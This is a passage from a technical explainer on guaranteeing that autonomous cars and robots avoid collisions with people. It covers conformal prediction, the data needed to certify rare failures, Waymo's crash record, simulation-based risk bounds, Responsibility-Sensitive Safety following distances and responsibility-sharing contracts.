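But this guarantee doesn't limit when the misses happen. Suppose a person waits at the kerb and the car makes ten forecasts a second for them. Each forecast is correct, so the radius shrinks by 10 cm per second, and after 8 s a radius of 80 cm has almost vanished. Then the person steps out and is outside the region. The long-run miss rate can still be 5%, with most of the misses happening when someone steps into the road. The radius grows only after a miss, and by then the car may already have hit the person.

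Adaptation can still improve average performance. Li and colleagues replaced the circles with ellipses that stretch in the direction of the largest recent errors. They simulated a robot among 20 people in a 12 by 12 m area, with the people moving differently than they had during training. The collision rate was 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points lower than with the best existing methods. The ellipses covered people's positions more often than adaptive circles did, while taking up 60% less area. The method also ran on a physical robot without further training. However, it limits the size of the region, so if errors often exceed the limit, the radius can't grow enough to restore the guaranteed average coverage.

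A learned margin has similar weaknesses. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate the safety margin while the robot operates, and the robot fell slightly short of its 99% safety target.

### Allowing for a changed environment

Behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as traffic or poor visibility. Robust conformal prediction allows for this with a larger radius. If a change of conditions can shift the distribution of errors by at most r in the order-∞ Wasserstein distance, adding r to the radius keeps the guarantee. If it can shift the distribution by at most η in total variation distance, coverage falls by at most η, so when η is 3%, the engineer can aim for 98% coverage to keep 95%.

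A single allowance for every possible condition could be very large, so Rahaman and colleagues reduce it by using conditions the robot can observe, such as traffic density. They train a diffusion model, a type of neural network that generates artificial data, to produce the forecast errors expected under those conditions. They calculate the radius from these errors and enlarge it to allow for differences between the artificial and real errors.

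They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with a coverage target of 90%. In the original data, the other two vehicles kept to their lanes, but in the ten test settings they drifted to around the middle of the corridor or beyond. When the robot planned its whole route in advance, a radius from the original data often led to collisions. A radius from artificial errors without the extra allowance also led to some collisions. With the allowance, the robot was almost always safe and coverage reached its target in all ten settings. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even where coverage was poor.

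Rahaman and colleagues estimate the size of the allowance from a few recordings made under the new conditions or, if there are none, from recordings made under similar ones. They point out that the size is impossible to know without prior knowledge. They leave changes caused by the robot itself to future work.

### Where the limits on people's reactions could come from

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for β from the equations of motion. It requires Lipschitz constants for how a person's next position depends on their current position and on the car, and β can grow exponentially with the horizon. For a pedestrian in their simulation who is always at least 0.8 m from the car, the formula gives a β of about 190 m for each 1 m/s of change in the car's planned velocity, but the car can push this pedestrian at most 5 m off course in the 5 s of the simulation. With such a β, κ stays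 below 1/3 only if an extra metre of radius changes the planned velocity by less than 2 mm/s.

They suggest estimating the constants from data instead, by trying several radii, measuring how far people's paths move, and using the steepest change found. In a simulator, the engineer can run the same person with the same random events under two plans and compare the paths directly. Nobody can do this with a real pedestrian, because the same crossing can't be repeated with only the robot's plan changed. Real recordings show only how the distribution of paths differs between plans. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues report no measurements on people. Cherenson and Panagou, who extend the approach to robot teams, assume that a similar constant is available, and derive it for a team that carries a load together. An engineer can derive such a constant when every robot's controller is known, but doesn't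 know the rules that determine how a pedestrian moves.

Sudden decisions also cause difficulty, because no finite β or Lipschitz constant exists for a pedestrian who steps out only when the car is more than 20 m away. It may be more useful to measure what fraction of people change their decision. Suppose the smallest gap that people accept is spread evenly between 15 and 35 m. Then a plan that brings the car 1 m closer at the moment of decision changes the choice of 5% of them. If nothing else changes, a region with 99% coverage under the old plan still has at least 94% under the new one.

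*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) uses this kind of limit for predictions that influence what they predict, such as credit scores. Its constant is the most the data distribution can shift, in total variation distance, per unit of change in the predictor. In the paper's lending example, the constant is the effect of a loan on repayment multiplied by the density of applicants near the cut-off. If the constant is 1 or more, no method can guarantee useful regions at the stable point for every environment with that constant, however much data it uses. Below 1, a guarantee is possible, but the amount of data needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − constant)², which is 4 for a constant of 0.5 and 100 for 0.9. These are worst-case results, so particular environments may be easier.

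Probably, most real pedestrians adjust their pace slightly and a few change their minds. Rahaman and colleagues describe a measure that allows for both, the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, in which every error may move a little and a small share may change completely. An engineer using it would need two numbers, one for the size of the small adjustments and one for the share of pedestrians who change their minds.

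A randomised trial could estimate both. The car would choose at random between two approaches to the crossing, both already known to be safe, and the engineer would compare how people moved. Applying the result to a third approach would be an extrapolation, so the plan should change in small steps. The trial would also need repeating, because people who learn that driverless cars always stop for them may step out at much smaller gaps.

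## How much data a guarantee about rare human behaviour needs

The tests of conformal prediction mostly allowed the prediction region to miss a person 10% or 15% of the time. These rates are good enough for comparing methods in a simulator, but a machine that can kill people needs a far lower failure rate. Halving the permitted rate at least doubles the data needed to prove that the machine meets it.

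### Failure rates that society might accept

Besides the 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft, He and colleagues cite a limit of 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. For automated cars, they cite a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", which half the respondents in a survey found acceptable. That rate is relative to the number of people, so an engineer can't convert it to a limit per trip without knowing how much the cars drive.

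Cheng and colleagues consider a car that makes plans for 10 seconds at a time. A failure bound of 0.001 per plan allows one violation per 10,000 seconds, or about one every three hours. They estimate from US road statistics that human drivers stay below 10⁻⁷, and they argue that machines need a bound of about 10⁻⁸, which is one violation in 32 years of continuous driving. The lowest bound they found in earlier work on predicting people was 0.001, and for most types of model it was no lower than 0.01.

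### A test on German motorways

Cheng and colleagues used highD, a dataset of vehicle movements that drones filmed above German motorways, to test whether the models could reach lower rates. They cut the recordings into 10-second trajectories. Each model received the first two seconds of a trajectory and the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars, and had to output a region that would contain the rest of the trajectory with probability 1 − ε. They compared the share of test trajectories that left the region with the share the model predicted.

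The task was much easier than real driving. Every test trajectory had close matches in the training data, with similar traffic around the car and a path within 2 feet (61 cm) over the first two seconds. An oracle gave each model the lane the driver was heading for. An error counted only if it occurred within a replanning horizon of two seconds, because a real planner keeps updating its plan. The results are therefore close to the best each type of model can do when there is no distribution shift.

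As mentioned earlier, the Gaussian and noisily rational models failed for rates below about 1%. Mixtures of two to four Gaussians were no better.

A model can fit ordinary driving well and still greatly underestimate how often rare events happen. Suppose a driver's sideways drift has a standard deviation of 10 cm in 99.9% of trajectories and 1 m in the other 0.1%, when the driver swerves. A Gaussian fitted to all trajectories has a standard deviation of 10.5 cm. It predicts that 4.6% of trajectories drift by more than two of its standard deviations, and the true share is 3.7%. Beyond five standard deviations, it predicts 6 in 10 million, but the true share is 6 in 10,000.

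More data doesn't fix this, because the shape of the distribution is wrong. Cheng and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data, where one kind of added noise produced about ten times as many violations as the fitted Gaussian predicted. Using wider regions isn't an easy fix either, because on the motorway a region of five standard deviations already reached into the neighbouring lanes, which would make it hard for another car to drive alongside.

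Quantile regression assumes no particular shape and is used to find the smallest region that contains a share 1 − ε of the training trajectories. It did much better than the Gaussian model for ε above 0.1, but its accuracy fell quickly below that, because hardly any recorded trajectories lie outside the region when ε is small. Even with a million artificial training points from the same distribution as the test points, it was accurate only for ε down to about 0.001.

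Scenario optimization, the method behind the sample-size formula for certificates, at least gives bounds no stronger than the data support. With 40,000 trajectories it reached a bound of about 10⁻⁴, but going further took too much computation. Its regions were conservative, with about 5% of test trajectories leaving them, compared with a bound of 14%. But few recordings matched any one situation, so the bounds for individual situations ranged from 2% to 41%.

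Generative models, which produce random future trajectories, were also too slow for checking very rare events. At 0.05 s per trajectory, generating the 10⁸ needed to check a rate of 10⁻⁸ would take almost two months. Faster hardware has largely solved this for simple models. A graphics processor simulated 8,192 walkers in 8 ms, and at that speed 10⁸ trajectories take about 100 seconds. However, there is still no guarantee that the generated trajectories have the right frequencies.

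### From thousands of trajectories to trillions of kilometres

Cheng and colleagues next measured how the lowest accurate ε depends on the amount of data. They counted an ε as accurate if the predicted and observed numbers of violations agreed to within a fixed factor. The amount of data required was proportional to 1/ε (r² = 0.995 for a straight-line fit), and the same pattern appeared on different motorways and in artificial data. Extending the line to ε = 10⁻⁸ gives trillions of kilometres of driving; all the cars and lorries in the US drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

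This extrapolates over several orders of magnitude, but theory supports the slope. Drawing a region that separates ordinary trajectories from rare ones is a classification problem, and a result from learning theory limits how little data can suffice for it. In the form that Cheng and colleagues use, the number of samples must be at least a constant times

(1/ε)·ln(1/ε) + v/ε,

where v is the model's VC dimension. For ε = 10⁻⁸, ln(1/ε) is about 18, so the second term dominates for any model with v well above 18. With v = 1,000, the formula gives about 10¹¹ samples, up to the constant.

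The limit applies to learning from examples alone, in the worst case over all possible distributions. An engineer who knows the shape of the distribution can need far less data. In the artificial tests, a Gaussian model trained on only 10,000 points predicted rare events well when the data really were Gaussian. Physical limits also help, because a region that contains everywhere a person could run can be defined without data on how often people run. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest replacing some of the learning with contracts, which are rules of behaviour that road users must obey.

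The limit also doesn't explain the whole projection, because a hundred million 10-second trajectories at 30 m/s add up to 30 million kilometres, not trillions. Most of the difference is presumably because Cheng and colleagues wanted accurate regions for each situation, and only recordings from nearly the same situation help estimate those. A conformal guarantee that holds on average over all situations needs just 10⁸ − 1 independent trajectories for ε = 10⁻⁸. But its radius would then be the largest forecast error among all those trajectories, perhaps for someone who drove through a red light, so a car that kept that far from everybody would rarely move.

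For sensors, engineers avoid such extreme requirements by combining independent parts. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian in one case in 100 million. Cheng and colleagues point out that independence isn't a fair assumption for predictions of human behaviour. Two forecasting models trained on similar recordings are likely to mispredict what the same runner will do.

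The models in this test date from 2021, and forecasters have improved since. A better forecaster makes smaller errors on ordinary trajectories, which allows tighter regions. But learning how often people do something that happens once in 100 million trajectories takes just as many recordings, unless the forecaster uses knowledge from outside them.

### No failures in n trials

An engineer can skip the model of people and count how often the whole machine fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives p ≈ 3/n, since −ln 0.05 is 3.0. So if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. The same calculation gave the 1% bound from 300 pedestrians, none of whom ran.

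The table applies the rule to a car that drives at 10 m/s, as at the crossing, so each 10-second plan covers 100 m. The human crash rates are the benchmarks Waymo uses for the cities where it operates. The death rate is the US average for 2025, from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*.

| Rate to demonstrate | Per 10-second plan | Failure-free driving needed |
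|---|---|---|
| Lowest bound in earlier work on prediction | 10⁻³ | 190 miles |
| Human drivers, crashes with any injury (3.77 per million miles) | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.8 million miles |
| Human drivers, serious injury or death (0.21 per million miles) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 14 million miles |
| Target of Cheng and colleagues | 10⁻⁸ | 19 million miles |
| US road deaths (1.10 per 100 million miles) | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 273 million miles |
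| Aircraft figure (10⁻⁹ per hour) | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 67 billion miles |

If failures do occur, the number 3 in the rule rises to 4.7 for one failure and 13.1 for seven.

### What the driverless record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Seven crashes injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected for human drivers. By the rule for seven failures, the rate of crashes that injure a pedestrian is below one per 20 million miles with 95% confidence, or about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per plan at 10 m/s.

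So a fleet can demonstrate a rate below 10⁻⁸ for one important type of failure without a model of people, because real pedestrians supplied the rare behaviour, including their reactions to the car. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues, because the count measures only how often the whole system failed on average. It doesn't provide a region that a planner could use, or a guarantee for a particular street or type of person.

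*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the US road safety institute IIHS, supports the direction of these figures but finds a smaller effect. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' overall, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so researchers can't calculate the same rates for them.

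Many of the remaining crashes seem to begin with someone else's error. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found serious mistakes by other drivers in many of them. A safety proof that covers only the car's failures would leave out these crashes, but Waymo's count includes crashes regardless of fault.

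Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of death rates. Even with no deaths, a fleet would need 273 million miles to show that its rate is below the US average for 2025, and one death would raise this to 431 million. Here too, deaths count regardless of who was at fault. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). The US average is also falling. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, and showing a lower rate than that would take 303 million miles without a death.

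The rule also assumes that all n trials test the same machine. Waymo's figures pool many software releases. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Counting each release separately would leave very little data for each. Understanding AI's estimate implies about 3.3 million miles a week, so a release used for four weeks would collect about 13 million miles. Even if it caused no serious injuries in that time, the upper limit on its serious-injury rate would be 0.23 per million miles, slightly above the human benchmark of 0.21. Pooling releases solves this problem only if new releases are at least as safe as old ones, and showing that requires a different kind of evidence.

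Waymo's good record on city streets also doesn't show that its cars are safe on other roads. The mileage comparison covers surface streets in cities without much snow. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them drove into an active construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing the traffic. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May.

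### Proving a bound in simulation

A developer also can't drive 273 million miles to find out whether a car is safe enough to drive at all. He and colleagues therefore want to do most of the counting in a simulator. They define residual risk as the probability that a scenario drawn from real operation ends in a failure, and they propose to prove that it lies below a threshold θ, improve the machine, and then prove a lower threshold. Scenarios that a formal method can verify as safe are set aside first. For the rest, it is enough to show that

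simulated failure rate + sampling error + machine error + environment error < θ.

Sampling error comes from the limited number of simulated runs. Machine error is the change in failure probability when the real machine replaces the simulated one, and environment error is the change when the real surroundings, including people, replace the simulated ones.

Simulation has a clear advantage over counting miles because the developer can rerun it after each software update, whereas a driving record has to start from zero. Each rerun needs fresh scenarios, because a car that engineers have corrected on a set of scenarios will look safer on that set than it is.

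Ordinary simulation would still need about 300 million failure-free runs to support a rate of 10⁻⁸. Among the remedies that He and colleagues name is importance sampling, which simulates dangerous cases more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. If p(x) is the probability of scenario x in the model and q(x) is the probability with which the computer draws it, then

failure probability ≈ average of f(x)·p(x)/q(x) over the runs,

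where f(x) is 1 if the run ends in a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that in the model one pedestrian in 100,000 sprints into the road, and that the car hits a fifth of the sprinters and nobody else. The true failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶, so a million ordinary runs would contain about two collisions. If half the simulated pedestrians sprint instead, each sprinter gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. In 1,000 runs there are about 500 sprinters and 100 collisions, and the estimate is 100 × 0.00002/1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁶, which matches the true probability. Its typical error is about 9%. Ordinary simulation would need 55 million runs for the same accuracy.

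The method depends on knowing which cases are dangerous. Suppose the car also hits one walker in a million because of a fault nobody has noticed. The true failure probability is then 3 × 10⁻⁶. But the 500 simulated walkers will almost certainly cross unharmed, so the estimate stays at 2 × 10⁻⁶ and its calculated error at 9%.

Another option that He and colleagues discuss is extreme value theory, which extrapolates from near misses to crashes, using measurements such as the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. The method can draw on events that are much more common than crashes, but it assumes a particular shape for the tail of the distribution, and He and colleagues warn that this assumption may not hold in most practical cases.

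### The simulator's model of people

In the sprinter example, 1,000 runs were enough because the model already contained the figure of one in 100,000. If the true share of sprinters is one in 10,000, the true failure probability is ten times the estimate, and running the model more times won't reveal the error. The engineer has to get the figure by observing people. To know it to within about 10%, the engineer needs to record about 100 sprinters among 10 million pedestrians.

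That is still better than waiting for collisions, because recordings of ordinary traffic can provide examples of sprinters without putting an unproved car on the road. In this example it reduces the data needed by only a factor of five, because a fifth of the sprinters get hit.

A guarantee can need much less data if a failure requires several unlikely events that the engineer can measure separately. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 runs, a parked van hides one in 1,000 until the last moment, and the car fails to stop for one in 100 hidden runners. If running and being hidden are independent, the risk is 10⁻⁸ per pedestrian. A recording of 100,000 pedestrians would contain about 100 runners and 100 hidden people, enough to estimate both shares roughly. But a child who can't see the car may be more likely to run. If 1% of hidden pedestrians run instead of 0.1%, the risk is ten times higher,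 yet the recording would contain only one hidden runner on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none. The 10⁻⁸ estimate therefore assumes independence, which the recording can barely test.

Setting aside verified scenarios doesn't reduce this problem. He and colleagues prove that it lowers the sampling error but leaves the machine error and the environment error unchanged. The sampling error falls because the runs can concentrate on the remaining cases. If 99% of scenarios are verified, 1,000 runs on the rest are equivalent to about 100,000 ordinary ones. The other two errors stay the same because verified scenarios never end in failure and so contributed nothing to them. The remaining scenarios are the unusual ones, for which data about people are scarcest.

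He and colleagues acknowledge that the environment error is hard to calculate. They suggest estimating how much more or less likely each scenario is in reality than in the simulator, but for rare scenarios this again requires real examples of them. They also treat the behaviour of surrounding drivers as largely independent of the machine's policy, so that ordinary traffic recordings can describe it. Drivers who make room for a self-driving car, or take advantage of its caution, don't fit this description.

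A driving record is a partial check on the simulator. Suppose a simulator had predicted one pedestrian injury per 100 million miles for a fleet with Waymo's record. The expected number over 271 million miles would be 2.7, and the chance of seeing seven or more would be 2%, so the developer would have good reason to distrust the simulator. The check is much weaker for rarer events. If the simulator predicts one death per billion miles and the true rate is three times as high, the fleet has a 44% chance of driving the whole distance without a death.

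## Rules and contracts between unlike agents

Engineers cannot feasibly record enough driving to measure how often drivers do something that happens once in 100 million trips, but road users have never needed such figures. Drivers pass oncoming cars within a metre or two because a rule sets which side of the road everyone must use. Engineers can base a proof on rules too, by stating what each agent must do and proving that nobody collides if every agent does it.

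### Promises that depend on each other

An assume-guarantee contract specifies what an agent assumes about the others and what it guarantees if they comply. The crossing proof already has this form. The car assumes that nobody moves faster than 2 m/s, and it guarantees that it will be at rest whenever someone is in its lane.

When both sides are machines, each guarantee may depend on the other. Suppose two warehouse robots, A and B, drive around the same loop, so that each is both ahead of the other and behind it. A never has to brake harder than an agreed limit if B keeps to the limit, and the same is true of B if A keeps to it. This looks like circular reasoning, but it is valid if each promise concerns the next time step:

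- If B has kept to the limit up to step k, A keeps to it at step k + 1.
- If A has kept to the limit up to step k, B keeps to it at step k + 1.

Suppose both robots keep to the limit at step 0 and at least one of them breaks it later. Before the step of the first violation, both robots had kept to the limit, so their promises required them to keep to it at that step too. A first violation is therefore impossible, so neither robot ever breaks the limit.

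The argument fails if the promises concern the same step. "A brakes gently whenever B does" and "B brakes gently whenever A does" are both true if neither robot ever brakes gently. It also fails if the promises have no deadline. If two robots at a doorway each promise to go through eventually, provided the other does, both can wait forever without breaking their promises.

### A safe following distance

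*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, applies this kind of induction to road traffic. It introduces Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. Under RSS, a car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

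For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

| Term | Meaning | Values | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_r·ρ | Distance the rear car covers at its present speed before it responds | 30 m/s for 0.5 s | 15.0 m |
| ½·a·ρ² | Extra distance if it is accelerating during that time | 3 m/s² for 0.5 s | 0.4 m |
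| (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) | Its braking distance from the speed it has then reached | 31.5 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² | 124.0 m |
| v_f²/(2B) | The front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts | 30 m/s, braking at 8 m/s² | 56.3 m |

The result is about 83 m. Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. The formula leaves enough room for this response, so the rear car never hits the front car as long as the front car never brakes harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* uses a theorem prover to confirm that the single-lane driving rule prevents collisions, and extends the proof to compiled code.

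When many cars are nearby, each pair of cars gives an upper limit on acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a plausible extra rule could easily spoil this. If a car also had to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, it could have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### The choice of numbers

If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance rises to about 94 m. A rear car that had left only 83 m and braked at 4 m/s² would hit the front car at 9.5 m/s. The rear car would stop in time if it braked at 8 m/s², so the formula's assumption of gentle braking leaves some room for error in practice, but the proof no longer applies.

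Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which explains the starting values in its RSS software, takes the braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s² from a rule of thumb in German driving schools, although it notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². If the front car could brake that hard, the following distance would have to be 102 m. With no limit on the front car's braking, it would have to be 139 m, as if the front car were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject assuming no limit as incompatible with normal traffic and want regulators to set the values.

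*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) sets its values to match another German rule of thumb, that the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour. The table shows how much these choices matter.

| Values | Response time | Acceleration | Own braking | Front car's braking | Safe distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 83 m |
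| *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* | 0.6 s | 5 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 53 m |
| Intel, automated car | 1 s | 3.5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 116 m |
| Intel, human driver | 2 s | 3.5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 182 m |

People drive much closer together than most of these values allow. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) found that highway drivers follow the car ahead by 1.42 s on average, or about 43 m at 30 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves describe 45 m as more than drivers commonly keep at that speed. An automated car that left 83 m would leave almost twice the usual gap.

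The proof of the formula also assumes that the rear car's guaranteed braking b is weaker than the front car's maximum B, which may be false for a car behind a lorry. If the car can guarantee 9 m/s² and the lorry brakes at no more than 5 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of zero at 30 m/s, because the car needs less room to stop. But the car closes in by 1 m before it responds and by another 2 m before it slows to the lorry's speed, so it needs a gap of 3 m. An engineer who enters separate values for each vehicle therefore has to check the gap throughout the manoeuvre as well as at the end.

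### How often drivers break the rules

A proof that a car won't rear-end the car ahead depends on how hard the car ahead brakes. The car can still be rear-ended if the driver behind it follows too closely, as many drivers do. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found that drivers in German recordings kept less than the safe distance about 8% of the time, assuming a reaction time of 1 s. In both German and Chinese recordings, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind.

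*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla et al., 2022) tested a simpler rule, a three-second gap, on recordings from six US cities. Just over half of drivers kept to it strictly, and almost 80% kept at least three quarters of the gap on average. The first figure includes drivers with nobody in front of them, so it overstates compliance. But three seconds is strict for a city. At 10 m/s it requires 30 m, while the RSS formula with the values in the example requires 16 m.

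Hard braking is more difficult to measure. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, compared four datasets. In two of them, 9% to 12% of road users accelerated or braked at more than 6 m/s² at some point, but almost nobody did in the dataset recorded by drones. One of the first two also contained speeds of nearly 100 m/s, so much of the apparent hard braking is probably sensor noise. An engineer who set the limit B from such data might be basing it mostly on sensor error.

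*Vision Zero* (2019) proposes to make people comply by adding RSS to human-driven cars, which would brake automatically whenever the driver came too close. It argues that ordinary emergency braking systems act too late because they use the time until a collision at the present speeds. A car at 10 m/s that is 3 cm behind one at 9.99 m/s counts as safe, since it would take 3 s to close the gap. The proposal could make the assumptions about other cars much more reliable, but only once most cars had the system, and it wouldn't change how pedestrians behave.

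### Avoiding blame and avoiding collisions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if all road users follow the rules. When somebody breaks them, they guarantee only that if two agents that can see each other collide, at least one of them broke a rule and is responsible. A car that follows every rule can therefore still crash, but never through its own fault as RSS defines it. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot ensure that the cars around it won't hit it.

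The duty to avoid accidents where possible reduces the difference. If another driver breaks a rule, the car must brake or swerve if this doesn't endanger anyone else. But the car plans its escape by assuming the other driver will carry on as before, and sometimes no escape exists.

Two vehicles can collide without either being responsible. Suppose a car follows another at the correct distance, and the leading car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The following car may be unable to stop before hitting that vehicle, while the leading driver, who broke the rules, isn't in the collision. RSS lets the following car assume that the leading car was keeping its own safe distance, because allowing for a hidden stationary vehicle would require much larger gaps.

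Whether a car is to blame for a collision matters to a court or an insurer, and perhaps to a manufacturer deciding whether to sell the car. The number of collisions matters more to the people inside, and it depends on how often others break the rules.

### A child who knows no rules

Suppose a child is standing at a crossing where pedestrians have a red light. Under RSS, an approaching car has priority and may assume that the child will stay on the pavement, so it can pass at normal speed. If the car from the crossing example is travelling at 10 m/s and the child steps out 10 m in front of it, the car hits the child at about 7 m/s. Under RSS, the car isn't responsible, because it was too close to stop when the child entered the road.

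Pedestrians have priority in a residential street, but the rules still depend on their stopping. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, someone standing in the road is assumed to accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then brake at the same rate. This person moves only 50 cm, so the car may plan to stop just outside a circle of that radius. A child who accelerates at the same rate to 3 m/s and keeps running covers about 5 m in the 2.5 s the car needs to stop. For someone already running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a distance of roughly 15 m, but the same values for response and braking give only about 5 m, so the 15 m figure seems to be a mistake.

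The obvious fix is a contract that requires nothing of the child beyond what physics ensures. The crossing proof then holds again, with a margin of 7.5 m for a child who can run at 3 m/s. RSS allows something similar for people hidden from the car, since the assumed limits on their speed may depend on the place. A regulator could set a higher assumed pedestrian speed outside a school than on a fast road with a pavement. The car would then have to drive slowly past vehicles parked near the school, which investigators asked about after the Santa Monica crash.

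### Dividing the duty to avoid a collision

When two machines approach each other, both can help to prevent a collision, and a contract can divide the work. With a barrier function that depends on both machines, the safety condition usually limits the sum of their contributions. For example, two vehicles driving towards each other might have to reduce their closing speed by at least r = 10 m/s every second:

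(braking of vehicle 1) + (braking of vehicle 2) ≥ r.

Suppose vehicle 1 is a car that can brake at 8 m/s² and vehicle 2 is a lorry that can brake at 4 m/s². An equal division requires 5 m/s² from each, which the lorry can't manage. Dividing the duty by manoeuvrability gives each vehicle the share

r·b₁/(b₁ + b₂) or r·b₂/(b₁ + b₂),

where b₁ and b₂ are the greatest braking each can achieve. The car brakes at 6.7 m/s² and the lorry at 3.3 m/s². Both can do their share whenever r is at most b₁ + b₂, so this division works in every case where braking alone can prevent the collision.

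But both vehicles have to use the same figures. If the car uses an incorrect figure of 6 m/s² for the lorry's maximum braking, the car brakes at only 5.7 m/s². Their combined braking is then 9 m/s² instead of 10, even though each brakes by its calculated share.

People's behaviour may reveal their shares even though they don't calculate them. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023) starts from an equal division and adds a correction γ to each agent's share, learned from data for each situation. The correction is positive for an agent that does more than half of the work and negative for one that does less. For instance, drivers joining a motorway might turn out to do 60% of the adjusting and those already on it 40%. The joint condition holds if the corrections add up to zero or more and every agent does its share.

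*Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) infers such shares for any number of agents. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) makes them probabilistic, which seems more realistic, since one driver may make room where another doesn't. However, a learned share describes what people have tended to do, and they haven't promised to keep doing it. If drivers on the motorway do 40% of the adjusting on average, a car that relies on 40% will sometimes meet a driver who does none.

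A robot can rely less on other agents by learning how far they depart from its model of them. *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems* (Cheng, 2021) describes a barrier condition with a margin that grows with the robot's uncertainty about their behaviour. In simulation, about half of the other agents headed blindly for their goals and the rest avoided collisions to varying degrees, but the robot didn't know which were which. In one example, the robot collided with another agent under an ordinary barrier condition but not under the new one. However, the margin comes from a Gaussian model of the other agents' behaviour, and Cheng's study of motorway driving found that such models are unreliable for rare events.

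### A game against a partly known person

An engineer can combine what is known about people with a worst case for what is unknown, instead of giving them duties. *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) does this with a stochastic game, which is like a Markov decision process but has two players who control different states.

Their model of a person comes from experiments in virtual reality in which people walked along a path, avoided obstacles and picked up litter. Each possible movement (left, straight on or right) gets a score for each of these three goals, based on the nearest waypoint, obstacle or piece of litter. The noisily rational model then turns a weighted sum of these scores into the probability of each movement.

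Sometimes the model doesn't determine the scores, because two obstacles may be equally near or the data may contain no similar situation. In such cases, Junges and colleagues list the possible probability distributions and let an adversary choose among them, while the robot chooses its own movements. A program called a probabilistic model checker then finds the robot's best strategy, using much the same calculation as robust value iteration. The result holds however the gaps in the human model are filled, but it depends on the probabilities the model does contain.

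A robot had to cross a grid of 8 by 8 cells, containing two obstacles, two pieces of litter and three waypoints, without entering the person's cell. One strategy had a calculated 92% probability of succeeding within 10 steps and 93% within 30. For another, the probabilities were 90% and 99%. These figures come from a simpler version without the adversary, in which a fixed rule decided between equally near objects.

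The number of states in the full game grows very quickly. With the same objects, the game had 16 million states on an 8 by 8 grid and 74 million on an 11 by 11 grid. One method solved the larger game in 70 hours, but extracting a strategy required a second method, which took up to 200 hours just to build the model. A 16 by 16 grid with four more waypoints had 3.1 billion states. Computers have improved since these times were recorded in 2018, but every extra object can still double the number of states.

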